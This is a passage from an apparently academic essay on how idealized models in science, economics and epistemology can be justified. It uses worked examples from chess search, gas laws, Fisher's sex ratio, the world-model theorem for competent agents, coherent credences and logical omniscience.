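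Luo and Chua also allow comparison with measurements, provided that the fit improves as scientists refine the model. An early calculation from Newton's law of gravity gave only about half the observed rate at which the Moon's elliptical orbit slowly turns. Some astronomers doubted the law until Alexis Clairaut carried the calculation one step further and the extra terms accounted for the difference. Bohr's model of the atom eventually failed even this looser standard. It predicted a constant of the hydrogen spectrum to three figures, and Arnold Sommerfeld improved it by adding relativity, but other discrepancies remained after every refinement, and physicists gave the model up.

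The correction test thus has two forms. The strict form requires a series of corrections, derived from theory and not fitted to the data, that bring the model's conclusion closer to the truth about the target, with a known error at each stage. The small-swing formula for the period of an undamped pendulum passes this test. The relaxed form requires only that the conclusion remain close enough to the truth for the purpose, or improve, when we replace the false assumption with one we have independent reason to think is more realistic.

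Luo and Chua acknowledge that some readers will find their account too permissive, and they don't mind if those readers decline to call some of these checks corrections. The looser standard depends heavily on what counts as "more realistic". Physicists could use a theory of molecules to judge the van der Waals equation, but there is no equally settled theory of how people or machines reason.

### A correction term for an agent

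Chess is a favourable case because a single number, the search depth d, connects the perfect player to more realistic ones. A program looks d turns ahead, counting each player's turn separately, and scores the resulting positions with Shannon's formula. It plays perfectly with no limit on d, and lowering d limits how much it can compute. Each time d increases by one, the change in a move's score is a correction.

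These corrections need not shrink steadily. Suppose the sides are level on material and White's queen can capture a defended pawn. At depth one, the capture gains a point. At depth two, Black takes the queen and the score falls to 1 − 9 = −8. At depth three, taking the queen exposes Black's king to checkmate, so Black must leave it alone and the score returns to 1. The corrections are +1, −9 and +9, whereas the pendulum's corrections at 90 degrees are 15.4, 2.2 and 0.4 percentage points. If a program stopped at depth two, its scores would give no indication of how wrong it was. Perfect chess therefore fails the strict form of the test, even though a deep enough search would always find the correct score.

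It does better on the relaxed form. The exact values of endings with only a few pieces are known, so a programmer could count how often a player with a budget of d throws away a win or a draw in them. That would show how deep a search must be before perfect play approximates it well, at least in endings. The figures might not hold for positions with many pieces.

Even so, the budget corrects only how far the player looks. The model would still need a rule for choosing which lines to look at, just as Knight's economic man would need intelligence. Computable versions of the universal prior also put a budget on calculation. A reasoner who doesn't know every logical truth could have a budget of deductive steps, but it would still need a way to choose which steps to take.

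## Showing that the false assumptions do not matter

A modeller who cannot correct a false assumption can sometimes show that the conclusion does not depend on it.

### Details that make no difference

Under Boyle's law, halving the volume of a thin gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. The usual explanation treats molecules as points that fly between the walls of a box without hitting each other. A molecule of mass m that crosses a box of length L at speed v hits the same end wall every 2L/v seconds and delivers momentum 2mv each time, which gives an average force of mv²/L. Dividing by the area of the wall gives a pressure of mv²/V, where V is the volume of the box, so halving V doubles the pressure.

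Real molecules collide with each other billions of times a second. According to Strevens, physicists leave the collisions out partly to signal that they contribute nothing to the explanation, as biologists do with luck. In the simplest case, two identical point-like molecules collide head-on and swap velocities, so the walls receive the same blows as if the molecules had passed through each other.

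Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, describes how Strevens tests whether a factor makes a difference, by removing it from a correct causal model and checking whether the model still entails the phenomenon. If it does, the factor makes no difference, and it is harmless to say something false about it. On this view, an idealized model combines an accurate account of the factors that make a difference with some false statements about factors that don't.

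Whether a false assumption matters depends on the conclusion drawn from the model. For example, a gas model that assumes molecules never collide with each other correctly predicts Boyle's law but greatly overestimates how fast perfume spreads through still air. Perfume molecules travel at hundreds of metres a second, but they take far longer to cross a room than that speed suggests because other molecules keep knocking them off course.

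Suppose shoppers each have £12 to spend on tea and coffee, and economists assume that every shopper picks the best possible combination. If an even split suits everyone's tastes at any price, each shopper spends £6 on tea, which buys six packets at £1 or three at £2. Now suppose the shoppers divide their money at random, with every split equally likely. They still spend an average of £6 on tea, which buys an average of six packets at £1 or three at £2. Gary Becker made a similar argument in 1962. The conclusion that people buy less tea when its price rises therefore doesn't depend on the assumption that shoppers choose well, though that assumption matters a great deal to whether they get what they want.

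Replacing careful shoppers with random ones is an example of the irrelevance test. Economists and biologists call a version of it robustness analysis. Its weakness is that modellers can try only the alternatives they think of. Shoppers who buy six packets of tea out of habit will still buy six when the price rises from £1 to £2, and will cut back only above £2, when they can no longer afford six. The conclusion that shoppers buy less when the price rises therefore holds if they choose at random, but not if they buy out of habit.

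### Patterns shared by very different systems

Batterman and Rice (2014) argue in *Minimal Model Explanations* that some models explain their targets even though they look almost nothing like them. In their view, these models are explanatory because of a demonstration that a whole class of systems will behave alike, since the details that distinguish them are irrelevant. Such a model is useful because it belongs to that class.

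Their main example is a model of flowing liquid called the lattice gas automaton. Points on a grid of hexagons each move in one of six directions, one step at a time. If the points that meet at a junction have velocities that cancel out, they all turn by 60 degrees. Real liquids aren't made this way, but with thousands of points and some averaging, the model reproduces the flow of a real liquid through a pipe, which is fastest in the middle and falls off towards the walls along a parabola.

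Batterman and Rice take their other example from the biologist Ronald Fisher, who asked why so many species have about as many males as females. Suppose a population has 100 males and 200 females, who produce 600 offspring. Each offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average six offspring each and the females three. Parents who tend to have sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and that tendency will spread until males are no longer scarce. The same argument works in reverse if females are scarce. If raising a son takes C_M resources and raising a daughter takes C_F, the population settles where parents as a whole put equal resources into each sex. The share of daughters is then C_M/(C_M + C_F), which is two-thirds if a son takes twice as much to raise. The argument includes nothing about how the animals find mates, what they eat or how their genes work.

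Physicists use a mathematical method called renormalization to show that details are irrelevant. *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (Povich 2016) describes a version for a grid of particles that each point up or down. One replaces each block of four particles with a single particle that points the way most of them did, shrinks the new grid to the old spacing, and repeats. Each round discards detail. The procedure eventually reaches a *fixed point*, a description that further rounds leave unchanged. All the systems that arrive at the same fixed point form a *universality class*. The lattice gas is in the same class as many ordinary liquids. In every system in that class, particles affect only their neighbours, the number of particles and their total momentum stay constant, and no direction is special.

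Sums of random quantities show how this works with much less physics. In a long series of coin flips, heads counts as 1 and tails as −1. We add these numbers in pairs and divide each sum by √2, which keeps the spread the same, then repeat the process on the results. *Excess kurtosis* measures how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with those of the bell curve, for which it is 0. It is −2 for a fair coin and about −1.27 for a die, and each round of pairing halves it. After ten rounds, when each number combines 1,024 flips or rolls, it is about −0.002 for the coin and −0.001 for the die. The other differences in shape fade too, and both distributions approach the bell curve, which pairing leaves unchanged.

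Only the average and the spread of the original quantity affect the result of this process. The number of heads in 10,000 flips is within 50 of 5,000 just over two-thirds of the time, and the total of 10,000 dice is within 171 of 35,000 about as often. Both ranges can be calculated from the average and the spread of a single flip or roll, without knowing anything else about coins or dice.

But not every random quantity belongs to this class. Imagine a lamp one metre from an endless straight wall, which flashes in a random direction towards the wall. The positions of the flashes follow a *Cauchy distribution*, which has a single hump in the middle, like the bell curve. It is natural to expect the average of many positions to settle down near the middle, as it would with coins or dice, but it never does. Mathematicians can encode a distribution in a function of a variable t, such that adding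 independent quantities multiplies their functions. For one flash the function is e^(−|t|), and for the average of n flashes it is

(e^(−|t|/n))^n = e^(−|t|).

The average of a million flashes is therefore exactly as scattered as a single flash. Either one lands more than ten metres from the middle about 6% of the time. Averaging doesn't reduce the scatter because very distant flashes are common enough to upset the average, however many flashes there are. To show that a quantity belongs to the bell-curve class, one has to show that its spread is finite, not just that its distribution looks like a bell. The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell, but its spread is not finite.

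### Objections to the class account

The philosopher Marc Lange raises three objections to Batterman and Rice's account in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”* (2015). First, if the lattice gas explains how water flows because both belong to the same class, then water should equally explain the lattice gas, which no physicist believes. Second, belonging to a class is itself a feature the model shares with its target, although Batterman and Rice deny that shared features do the explaining. Third, Batterman and Rice consider an explanation based on, say, the symmetry of liquids inadequate unless it also explains why liquids have that symmetry, but Lange replies that a complete explanation can still raise further questions.

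*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice by arguing that they want to explain a pattern across many systems, not the behaviour of any one. The renormalization argument, rather than the lattice gas itself, explains why water, oil and the lattice gas all flow alike, and so why an engineer can use the lattice gas to study the others. This seems a good answer to the worry that water would also explain the model. But it is harder to see how anyone could describe a class without mentioning something its members share.

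Povich objects that renormalization shows that the details are irrelevant but not why. Similarly, the cerebellum seems to be irrelevant to consciousness even though it has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, but knowing this doesn't explain why it is irrelevant. He also doubts that an explanation needs to include why the details are irrelevant. We can understand that apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly round, without knowing why they are all round or why colour has no effect on rolling. For Povich, a model explains by correctly representing what the phenomenon depends on, so that people can work out what would have happened if things had been different. Fisher's model does this because it gives the sex ratio that would result if sons took more parental resources to raise.

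Povich is probably right about what an explanation requires, but Batterman and Rice's demand makes more sense for someone deciding whether to rely on a model. Povich's examples show why. Liquid crystals often have rod-shaped molecules that line up in a preferred direction, so the ordinary equations of flow fail for them without extra terms. Bees don't fit the equal-cost version of Fisher's model. To know in advance that the lattice gas will work for water and not for liquid crystals, one must know which features put a liquid in the class and check whether each liquid has them.

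### Distortions that affect the whole model

Strevens's account works only if we can separate the true parts of a model from the false ones. Rice denies that this is possible for many of the best models in science. The lattice gas model misdescribes the particles, their motion and their interactions, so very little of it is accurate. Rice calls such models *holistic distortions*.

Rice's main argument concerns phase transitions, such as water boiling. Physicists represent a transition as an abrupt change in some property at an exact temperature. But they calculate the properties of a finite number of particles from a finite sum of smooth terms, so those properties always change smoothly. Abrupt changes appear only in the limit of infinitely many particles. Rice concludes that assuming infinitely many particles distorts the process that produces the transition, not just an irrelevant background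 detail, and that the explanation needs this assumption because renormalization requires the same limit.

Norton's distinction between approximation and idealization weakens this argument. A kettle holds more than 10^24 molecules of water, and for that many the smooth curve is too steep to distinguish from a jump with any thermometer. The abrupt change is therefore a good approximation to a property of the finite system, and we don't need to posit an infinite one. But Rice's more general point still holds. We can't always list a model's false assumptions and show one by one that they don't matter, because each may affect how the others work.

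The false assumption that an agent knows all of logic is a serious problem for models of reasoning because it affects their account of how the agent learns from evidence, as well as what the agent knows about logic. Conditionalization depends on knowing which possibilities the evidence excludes, and it often takes logic to work that out. A detective who learns that the back door was locked may need an hour to see that this clears the gardener, but a model with this assumption would have the detective see it immediately.

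Rice's remedy is to justify the model as a whole by showing that it belongs to the same universality class as its target. *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* proposes this as a general standard for using idealized models to explain. Physicists can meet this demanding standard for liquids because they have equations for both the model and the target, and a procedure that simplifies both. Nobody has an equivalent procedure for turning a description of a human brain into a description of an ideal reasoner.

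### Success in prediction

Milton Friedman offered economists a much easier defence of false assumptions in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. An expert billiard player can't calculate the angles and solve the equations of motion, but he makes shots *as if* he could, so a theory that assumes he can will predict his shots very well. Friedman thought firms likewise behave as if they calculated how to maximize their profits, partly because firms that do otherwise tend to go out of business.

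The ideal gas model predicts pressure well, so it would be silly to reject it for its false assumptions. But the billiard player shows how this defence can fail. Suppose someone replaces the cloth with a slower one and tells the player exactly how much slower it is. A player who really solved equations would change one number and keep making the same shots, while a player who learned by practice would probably miss a few first. The model's success on the old table therefore can't show that the false assumption that players solve equations is harmless in general.

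Friedman's defence also depends on the theory making real predictions. If a theorist can choose an agent's goals after seeing what it did, some set of goals will always make its behaviour look optimal. Because the theory would then fit any behaviour, it predicts nothing. The prediction test therefore checks whether a model rules anything out, and whether its fitted quantities still work in a new setting.

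The cook can show how this works. Suppose that an omelet is worth one unit per egg, that there are n good eggs in the bowl, and that washing a saucer costs c. If the next egg is rotten with probability p, breaking it into the bowl has an expected utility of (n + 1)(1 − p), and using the saucer has (n + 1) − p − c. The two are equal when

np = c.

Suppose the cook has five eggs in the bowl and starts using the saucer when the chance of a rotten egg passes 5%. Then c must be 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. This only fits the model to the cook's behavior, since almost any switching point would have given some value of c. But the model now predicts that the cook will switch at 2.5% with ten eggs in the bowl and at 12.5% with two. If the cook still switches at 5% with ten eggs, the prediction is wrong. A defender could reply that the cost of washing a saucer is 0.5 when there are ten eggs in the bowl. That would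 restore the fit, but if the defender can choose a new cost for every bowl, the model no longer predicts when the cook will switch with the next one.

### What different agents might have in common

The class defence works for agents only if some property guarantees a pattern of behaviour whatever the agents are made of. Friedman's remark about firms suggests that competition might do this. Competence might also do it, since perhaps all agents that are good at enough tasks must be alike in some respect.

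Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a result of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, where each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent can always see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of things to bring about, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ = 0.1, for example, the agent must succeed at least 90% as often as a perfect agent would.

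The theorem shows that anyone who can observe which actions such an agent chooses for different goals can work out the probabilities that govern its environment. If an action leads to a certain state with probability P, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot is pushing a door that sticks, and each push opens it with probability 0.7. The robot's goal is to push the door 100 times and either have it open at most r times or have it open more than r times, and its first move commits it to one of these. A perfect robot will bet on "more than 50" when r is 50 and on "at most 90" when r is 90. As r rises, it changes its bet at 70, which reveals that the door opens about 70% of the time. An imperfect robot may change its bet a little early or late, which makes the estimate less exact.

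If an event has a probability of one half, the choices of an agent with δ = 0.1 that can handle goals of depth 101 must reveal that probability to within 0.075. At a depth of 10,001, this error bound falls to 0.0075. Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as a perfect one must reveal the probability to within about 0.022 at that depth. But for a rare event with a probability of 0.001, the error bound at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about how often the event happens.

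The result holds regardless of the agent's internal design or training, and it doesn't assume that the agent has consistent preferences or maximizes expected utility. It differs from the theorems economists use to describe people as expected utility maximizers, which assign beliefs to an agent without showing that those beliefs match the world. Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to assign beliefs and values even to an agent that acts at random. Their own theorem recovers the real probabilities, and it doesn't apply to a random agent, which wouldn't be competent enough.

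Another experiment tested how much the strict assumption about competence matters. Agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions all failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The environment was small, but this is the kind of check the irrelevance test requires, because the conclusion still roughly held when an assumption was violated.

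However, the property these agents share is rather limited. A giant table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, because its entries would contain the information about the door, but it would never plan or consider anything. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they have shown that a model of the world exists in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it. They also prove that an agent concerned only with the results of its next action needs no such model. To open a door with one push, it has to know which push is most likely to work, but not how likely that push is to work.

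Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, examines the remaining assumptions. The paper extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random, provided that δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent can't fully see. The extension to partly hidden environments defines goals by what really happens, so, oddly, an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell. If goals concern only what the agent observes, the result can fail. For example, if every state looks the same, an agent can do as well as possible without knowing anything about how the states change.

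The assumption of competence at every goal may be the hardest to satisfy. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that no agent can achieve this if the world is much bigger than anything the agent could represent. The paper therefore tries to establish only which parts of an environment an agent must have modelled accurately. A delivery robot, for example, might count as competent inside its warehouse but not in the street outside.

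## Ideals as standards for limited reasoners

When a theorist uses a model to predict how people choose, it counts against the model if they choose differently. A *normative model* describes how people should reason or choose, so it can be correct even if they don't follow it. In Simon's guessing experiments, for example, the best strategy was still the best although almost nobody followed it.

A normative model that could not be wrong would be as empty as a theory that fits any behaviour. Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, treats considered judgments about what is rational as the data a normative model must fit. A counterexample is then a person who breaks one of the model's rules but who, on reflection, has done nothing irrational. A theorist can also show that two proposed rules conflict, or that a rule has consequences nobody would accept. Such evidence is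 weaker than a measurement because careful people disagree about what is rational, but critics can still use it to test a model.

### Which assumptions are norms

In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Jennifer Carr distinguishes *descriptive idealizations*, which are simplifications, from *normative idealizations*, which are standards of perfect rationality. She thinks the usual theory of credences is both, but holds that its rules are genuine norms that apply to real people, who fail to satisfy them.

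The philosopher Mark Colyvan is more suspicious. He argues that many so-called norms of rationality are simplifications that make life easier for theorists, much like the assumption in fluid mechanics that liquids can't be compressed. Beck and Jahn (2021), in *Normative Models and Their Success*, apply a similar distinction to the four standard assumptions of expected utility theory:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
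- Transitivity: an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: an agent who prefers A to B still prefers A when each is mixed, with the same probability, with a third option C.
- Continuity: if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B.

Beck and Jahn think transitivity is the only axiom we can confidently call a norm. Independence has been in dispute since the 1940s. Completeness is false of people who find two careers impossible to compare, and there seems to be no reason why they should compare them. Continuity mainly makes the mathematics convenient, and it would be odd to criticize someone for having no exact odds at which a sandwich is as good as a gamble between a banquet and no lunch.

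Roussos argues that an assumption's status depends on why a modeller makes it. An economist may assume that preferences are transitive because most people's roughly are, while a philosopher assumes it because they ought to be. Roussos therefore wants each normative model to come with a key, of the kind Nguyen and Frigg propose, that separates its norms from its side effects. Logics of knowledge can also be read either way, and Audrey Yap reads them as idealized descriptions.

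His main example concerns comparative confidence. Suppose a commuter is more confident of rain than of a late train, and more confident of a late train than of a colleague's illness, but has never compared rain with the illness. A standard model assigns the three claims numbers, such as 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and so implies that the commuter is more confident of rain than of the illness. If every feature of the model were a norm, the commuter would be irrational for lacking that opinion.

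Roussos reads the model differently, using an idea from Richard Jeffrey and James Joyce. The commuter may leave the gap, but if the commuter fills it, the completed set of opinions should be coherent. The commuter passes, because "rain is likelier than illness" would fit. Someone who holds the other two opinions but already thinks that illness is likelier than rain fails, because no three numbers can be ordered that way. Under this key, only the order of the numbers means anything, since the commuter's opinions fit 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 just as well.

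### When to follow a normative model

It is puzzling that a false description of someone could give that person a reason to act. One explanation is that normative models work like arguments. For example, if you ought to live healthily, and you can't do so without exercise, then you ought to exercise. But Beck and Jahn point out that this argument fails if its factual premise is false, and models make many false assumptions. A defender can reply that the assumptions are close enough to the truth. Beck and Jahn answer that what counts as close enough depends on whether the model gives good advice, which is what we wanted to find out.

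The problem seems less circular than they suggest, because one can sometimes show that a false assumption makes no difference to a decision without knowing beforehand which decision is right. In the omelet example, a cook who could distinguish only tenths would value using the bowl at 5.9 instead of 5.88 and the saucer at 5.7 instead of 5.73, and would still use the bowl.

Beck and Jahn prefer another explanation, in which a normative model extends judgments that people already have good reason to hold. One of their examples is a study by Bleichrodt and colleagues, who asked people to rank medical treatments. Some treatments were sure to add a given number of years of life, while others might add more years or kill the patient at once. The researchers fitted a descriptive model to the answers, derived an expected utility model from it, and used the second model to advise people how they should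 have ranked the treatments. According to Beck and Jahn, participants have some reason to accept this advice where they are unsure, but only if the model agrees with many judgments they are already confident in. They admit that even then the reason is fairly weak.

Roussos objects that this account doesn't explain why a pattern in old judgments should continue in new cases. Scientists expect a pattern to continue when they think a stable mechanism produces it, but Beck and Jahn offer no equivalent for norms. Their account also provides no way to tell where the advice will become unreliable, or why it is right when it is. A machine-learning system that reproduced people's judgments would qualify as a successful normative model even if nobody knew how it worked. These objections seem strong, particularly the second, because people most want advice about unusual choices, where past agreement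 is the poorest guide.

Roussos would instead examine how a conclusion depends on the simplifications, as in this example from voting theory. Suppose one voter ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. In 1983 William Gehrlein found that such cycles become more likely as the number of voters grows, which made democracy look rather irrational. But he had assumed that every possible ranking was equally likely. Christian List later proved that with suitable departures from exact equality, however slight, the chance of a cycle approaches zero as the number of voters grows. Gehrlein's conclusion therefore came from a simplification that nobody had defended as a norm or as a fact about voters.

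### Many partial models

If models depend this much on their purposes, perhaps we shouldn't expect one model to cover all of rational belief. Daniel Greco argues for this view in his 2023 book *Idealization in Epistemology*. An ambitious modeller hopes for a single accurate theory, while a modest modeller accepts a collection of partial, somewhat inaccurate models. Greco thinks philosophers have followed the example of fundamental physics when they should have followed economics. A modest modeller can treat the same evidence as certain in one problem and doubtful in another, without needing a general rule for when to switch.

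In the review *Daniel Greco’s Idealization in Epistemology*, Roussos (2024) largely accepts this modesty but complains that Greco sometimes switches between two meanings of "ideal". Greco worries that calling models of logically perfect believers idealized would invite people to look for different models of "non-ideal agents like us". Roussos replies that a model can represent ordinary people as logically perfect, just as a cartoon can represent Churchill as a bulldog. Anyone studying mistakes in logic still needs a model that contains mistakes, even though all models simplify.

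In *Idealization in epistemology*, a review of the same book, Thorstad thinks Greco isn't modest enough. Greco argues that theorists can do without outright belief and use only credences. Thorstad answers that Bayesian models are popular for perception and memory but have done much less well for how people monitor their own thinking, which seems to depend largely on feelings of confidence or error.

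Thorstad's other worry bears more directly on ideals as standards. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran east-west, that the nearby railway ran north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Greco would always describe Lewis's beliefs as consistent, but would attribute different beliefs to him depending on the behaviour to be explained. If there is no fact about whether Lewis's beliefs were consistent, though, it is hard to see how anyone could criticize him for inconsistency.

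Modesty also makes models harder to refute, since a defender can say that any awkward case is outside a model's scope. In an earlier paper, Roussos sensibly proposes that modellers state the scope before anyone raises counterexamples.

### A standard that nobody can meet

Carr defends ideal theories against the common objections that people can't be obliged to do the impossible, and that a standard everyone fails is pointless because it doesn't separate careful thinkers from conspiracy theorists. Carr argues that "ought" always depends on a ranking of possibilities from better to worse and on a set of circumstances that we hold fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true because the second holds more circumstances fixed. Similarly,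 a thinker ought never to lose any evidence, but one who has forgotten some ought to have credences that fit what remains. The ideal is what one ought to believe when no mental limitations are held fixed.

Amartya Sen raised a different objection to ideal theories of justice. We can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing which is the highest in the world. Similarly, perhaps we can compare imperfect thinkers without knowing what a perfect one would be like. Carr answers that comparisons between imperfect thinkers are partly a matter of convention. Someone might leap from the axioms of arithmetic to Lagrange's theorem that every natural number is the sum of four squares. This inference can never lead from truth to falsehood, but we would ordinarily dismiss it as a lucky guess. Carr, drawing on work by Sinan Dogramaci, suggests that people can trust each other's conclusions only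 if they share a small set of rules. This leap isn't in our set, but other small sets might have served equally well. There is also no sharp line between limitations that excuse a thinker, such as a poor memory, and those that count as irrational, such as overestimating one's own driving ability.

This is a good defence of studying the ideal, since it may be the only part of the ranking that isn't arbitrary. But it doesn't show that the ideal is a useful guide for people who can't reach it. Carr recognizes this, noting that "second-best need not be what’s quantitatively closest to best". The person who makes the leap to Lagrange's theorem reasons more like a perfect thinker than the rest of us do, but ordinary standards of rationality forbid the leap.

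### The approach test

People often recommend approximating an unreachable ideal as closely as possible. For instance, someone who calls the universal prior a "gold standard" for practical learning methods usually hopes that better methods will resemble it more. This assumes that a limited reasoner does better by coming closer to the ideal. The approach test checks this assumption.

Correcting only one of an agent's mistaken beliefs can make its decision worse, even in a very simple choice. Suppose a bet costs 45 and pays 100 with probability 0.5. It is worth 50 on average, so an agent should take it. An agent that believes the bet pays 80 with probability 0.6 values it at 0.6 × 80 = 48 and accepts. If the agent then learns the true probability but still believes the payoff is 80, it values the bet at 0.5 × 80 = 40, so it declines and gives up an average profit of 5.

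The agent's original errors had nearly cancelled. Correcting only the payoff is no safer, because it raises the estimate to 0.6 × 100 = 60, which leads to the right decision at a price of 45 but the wrong one at a price of 55. The original estimate of 48 would have led to the right decision at both prices. If the agent had instead overestimated both quantities, correcting either one would have brought the estimate closer to 50. Whether a partial correction helps therefore depends on the errors that remain.

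Economists call this problem the theory of the second best, after a 1956 paper by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. They showed that if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for an ideal outcome, meeting the others may no longer be desirable. Suppose a factory makes a chemical at a cost of 2 per tonne, and each tonne does 4 worth of damage to the neighbours. Buyers will take 12 − P tonnes at a price of P. The best output, once the damage is counted, is 6 tonnes, which gives a total benefit of 18 after all costs. A monopolist who ignores the damage charges 7 and sells 5 tonnes, for a total benefit of 17.5. Competition is part of the ideal, but introducing it without also dealing with the pollution would push the price down to 2 and sales up to 10 tonnes, reducing the total benefit to 10.

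According to the theory, a feature that a perfect agent would have won't necessarily make an imperfect agent better off. Anyone who concludes that it would benefit an imperfect reasoner needs a separate argument. But the theory doesn't imply that partial improvements usually fail.

### Routes towards coherence

Julia Staffel offers such an argument for the ideal of coherent credences in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019). Konek sets out her strategy in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*. The first step is to identify something valuable that a thinker can have in full only by meeting the ideal. The second is to show that it comes in degrees. The third is to find a measure of distance from the ideal on which getting closer brings more of it. Not everything valuable comes in degrees. *Settling the Unsettled*, a critical notice of Staffel's book, gives the example of a dream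 job, which is worth nothing to the second-best candidate.

Staffel argues that accuracy comes in degrees. A common measure of inaccuracy, the *Brier score*, squares the gap between each credence and the truth value (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one) and adds up the squares. Suppose Joshua has a credence of 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it will land tails. His score is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 whichever way it lands. He would also sell a bet that pays a dollar on heads and another that pays a dollar on tails for 20 cents each, so anyone who buys both is certain to win 60 cents from him.

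| Credence in heads, tails | Brier score if heads | Brier score if tails | Certain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.68 | $0.60 |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | $0.40 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | $0 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.28 | $0 |

As Joshua moves from 0.2 and 0.2 towards 0.5 and 0.5, he becomes more accurate whatever happens and his guaranteed loss shrinks, so he benefits even if he never reaches perfect coherence.

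Plotting credence in heads on one axis and credence in tails on the other shows why. The coherent pairs lie on a straight line from (1, 0), the truth if the coin lands heads, to (0, 1), the truth if it lands tails. The Brier score is the squared distance from a pair of credences to whichever of these points is the truth. Joshua's nearest coherent pair is (0.5, 0.5). If he moves straight towards it, he approaches the line at a right angle and gets closer to both ends. Moving to (0.8, 0.2) also makes him coherent, but takes him further from (0, 1). If the coin then lands tails, his score will be 1.28, nearly twice what it was before. So the guarantee applies to moving straight towards the nearest coherent pair, and a thinker who becomes more coherent by another route may end up less accurate.

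Konek shows that even the direct route can lead to worse decisions. Suppose Joshua knows that the coin has only a 20% chance of landing heads, so his credence of 0.2 in heads was right and only his credence in tails was wrong. He must choose between option F, which gives him 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and option G, which gives him −1 if it lands heads and 6 if it lands tails. Given the true chances, F is worth 3.8 and G is worth 4.6. If Joshua relies on his credence in heads, he correctly chooses G at first, but he switches to F when that credence passes one third on its way to 0.5. If he relies on his credence in tails, he chooses F both before and after the move, because that credence would have to exceed two thirds for him to choose G. He should have moved towards 0.2 and 0.8, because moving to 0.5 and 0.5 removes his certain loss but makes his choices worse in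 one case and no better in the other.

Konek concludes that protection against certain loss is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. A conspiracy theorist and an expert forecaster may both be perfectly coherent, and so equally safe from certain loss, but we should still prefer to act on the forecaster's credences. He keeps Staffel's strategy but replaces this measure with scores such as Brier's, which can measure how well credences guide choices across many possible decisions, as well as how accurate they are. If the scores used for accuracy and guidance are similar enough, some way of becoming more coherent is guaranteed to improve both accuracy and guidance.

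Staffel's argument doesn't apply directly to the agent with the bet, whose beliefs were coherent but false. Choosing the right route still helps that agent, though. If the agent corrects the probability and the payoff together, in proportion, the estimate rises steadily from 48 to 50. Halfway, it is 0.55 × 90 = 49.5. At a price of 45, the agent makes the right decision at every point along this route, but has to know about both errors to follow it.

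Staffel acknowledges that her theory doesn't tell particular thinkers how to change their credences. They may have evidence that favours one change over another, as Joshua did, or better uses for the effort. They will also get new evidence while their credences are still incoherent, and conditionalization isn't defined for such credences. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, propose a property that plans for learning should have whether or not the thinker starts coherent. Even finding the nearest coherent credences can be difficult. It is easy for a coin that must land heads or tails, but a thinker with opinions on a thousand related claims would first have to work out which combinations of them could be true together.

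## Logical omniscience and the cost of thinking

The obvious way to find out which claims could be true together is to write out a truth table, but the table quickly becomes too long to check. It has a row for every combination of true and false, so each additional independent claim doubles its length. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak used the example of 138 claims, far fewer than most people believe. The table for these would have 2^138 rows, or about 3.5 × 10^41. Even a machine that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would need about 60 billion years, over four times the age of the universe.

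A logically omniscient agent has all the answers from the start, without having to compute them. Truth tables are a crude way to compute them, and good programs can often solve much larger problems by using the problems' structure. But no known method is fast on every problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

### Knowing everything that follows

Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) founded modern epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge. In Hintikka's models, a person knows a claim if it is true in every possibility that the person's information leaves open. If p implies q, then q is true in every possibility where p is true, so anyone who knows p also knows q. A person who knows the axioms of arithmetic therefore knows every theorem, including those that nobody has proved. This result follows from the definition of knowledge, so no separate assumption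 can be dropped to avoid it.

Probability theory similarly requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Even before calculating the digit, a coherent reasoner must be as sure of this claim as of 1 + 1 = 2 if it is true, and must give it a credence of 0 if it is false.

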